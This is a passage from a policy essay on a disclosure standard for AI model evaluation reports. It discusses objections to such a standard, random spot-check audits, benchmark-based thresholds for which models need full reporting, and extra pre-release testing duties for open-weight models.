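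### Objections to a standard

Only a few details on the list could help attackers if published. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, already considers human baselines and a redacted sample question suitable for the public in most cases. It suggests that developers could also publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation and their general approach, such as giving the model tools. It would keep exploitable weaknesses private until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, such as 12 months. Without the time limit, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

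Companies also want to protect trade secrets, but the list consists mostly of quantities, dates and outcomes, which are of limited use to a rival. Only an auditor would see the training data itself. Some useful disclosures would take only one line. For example, the Forum notes that a developer may want to say publicly that it excluded certain data, such as virology, from training. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from a statement that the company filters "harmful" content.

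The burden on small developers is a more serious concern. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that testers often don't have, especially in small organisations. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms filled in by hand have generally not caught on, so their tool extracts what it can from existing sources. But running tests usually costs far more than describing them, and a small developer could answer several items with "not tested". A short version of the list for a modest model shouldn't take much longer than the 40 minutes a Hugging Face employee averaged per detailed card.

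Readers may also ignore another long document. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Developers could publish the same facts in two forms. Reuel and colleagues' tool gives researchers a list of missing settings, while other readers see the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A release report could similarly open with a one-page summary of the twelve items in a fixed order. OpenAI already publishes a short safety overview for Astra, but it chose which points to include and in what order. With a fixed order, readers would notice if a developer left out an awkward item.

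Any checklist can turn into box-ticking. ISED warns that overly rigid standards encourage gaming, and xAI's score of about 80% for coverage shows how little a full set of headings can mean. The standard should therefore not add the items up into a score. Reuel and colleagues also avoid grades and pass marks. Spot checks would be a better incentive. If a report contains n factual claims, m of them are false and an auditor checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one is

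1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

If 10 of a report's 200 claims are false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one false claim. Spot checks can't make a weak test informative, but a specialist can recognize a weak test from an accurate description of it.

### Which models need the full list

ISED recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. Every developer could report the model's exact version, its known limits, what nobody tested, and later corrections. The full list would apply only to the most capable models.

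Training compute is a poor way to identify them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of the computing power used in pretraining is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, although later training may have taken the total past the EU's. Yet DeepSeek reports that the model matches GPT-5.4 in competitive programming and trails the best closed models in reasoning by only about three to six months.

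A trigger based on dangerous-capability tests has a different problem, because a developer could avoid the full list by not running them. A better trigger would use public benchmarks of general ability, which outsiders could check themselves. The full list would apply to any model that performs about as well on these benchmarks as an earlier model whose developer decided it needed extra safeguards against serious misuse.

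General ability is only a rough guide to danger, so the trigger would include some harmless models and miss some specialized ones, such as a small model built for biology. Contamination could also inflate a less capable model's score enough to include it, but that mistake would only create extra paperwork. Regulators would need to review the trigger level regularly, because ordinary developers will eventually be able to build models that only a few can build today.

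### Open-weight releases

A highly capable open-weight model needs more scrutiny before release than a comparable closed one, because the developer can't recall it. If someone discovers a serious danger 30 days after release and the developer of a closed model takes two days to respond, people are exposed for 32 days. If copies of an open-weight model with the same danger remain useful to attackers for two years, people are exposed for about 23 times as long.

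Closed developers can also widen access gradually. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. An open-weight developer loses that control when it uploads the weights, but it could offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later.

Three additions to the list would make sense for open-weight models. The developer should test a version with its refusals removed and another with extra training on harmful tasks, since users can make both. At least one outside tester should finish early enough for the developer to act on the results before uploading the weights. The developer should also publish the report before the weights, so that other experts can object while a delay is still possible.

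The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a U.S. House bill from March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for large models, but according to ConductAtlas, fully open-source models would be exempt. Open-weight developers could reasonably report less about behaviour that anyone can measure after downloading a model, such as refusals or factual errors. An exemption makes much less sense for training accidents and internal incidents, which the weights don't reveal, or for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders may discover too late.

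Extra duties could also discourage companies from publishing weights, which would deprive researchers of the best access they have. And if equally capable weights are already available, one more release adds little risk. Its developer could cite the published tests of the earlier model and show that the new one is no more dangerous. Most of the extra work would then fall on the first developer to publish weights at a new level of capability.
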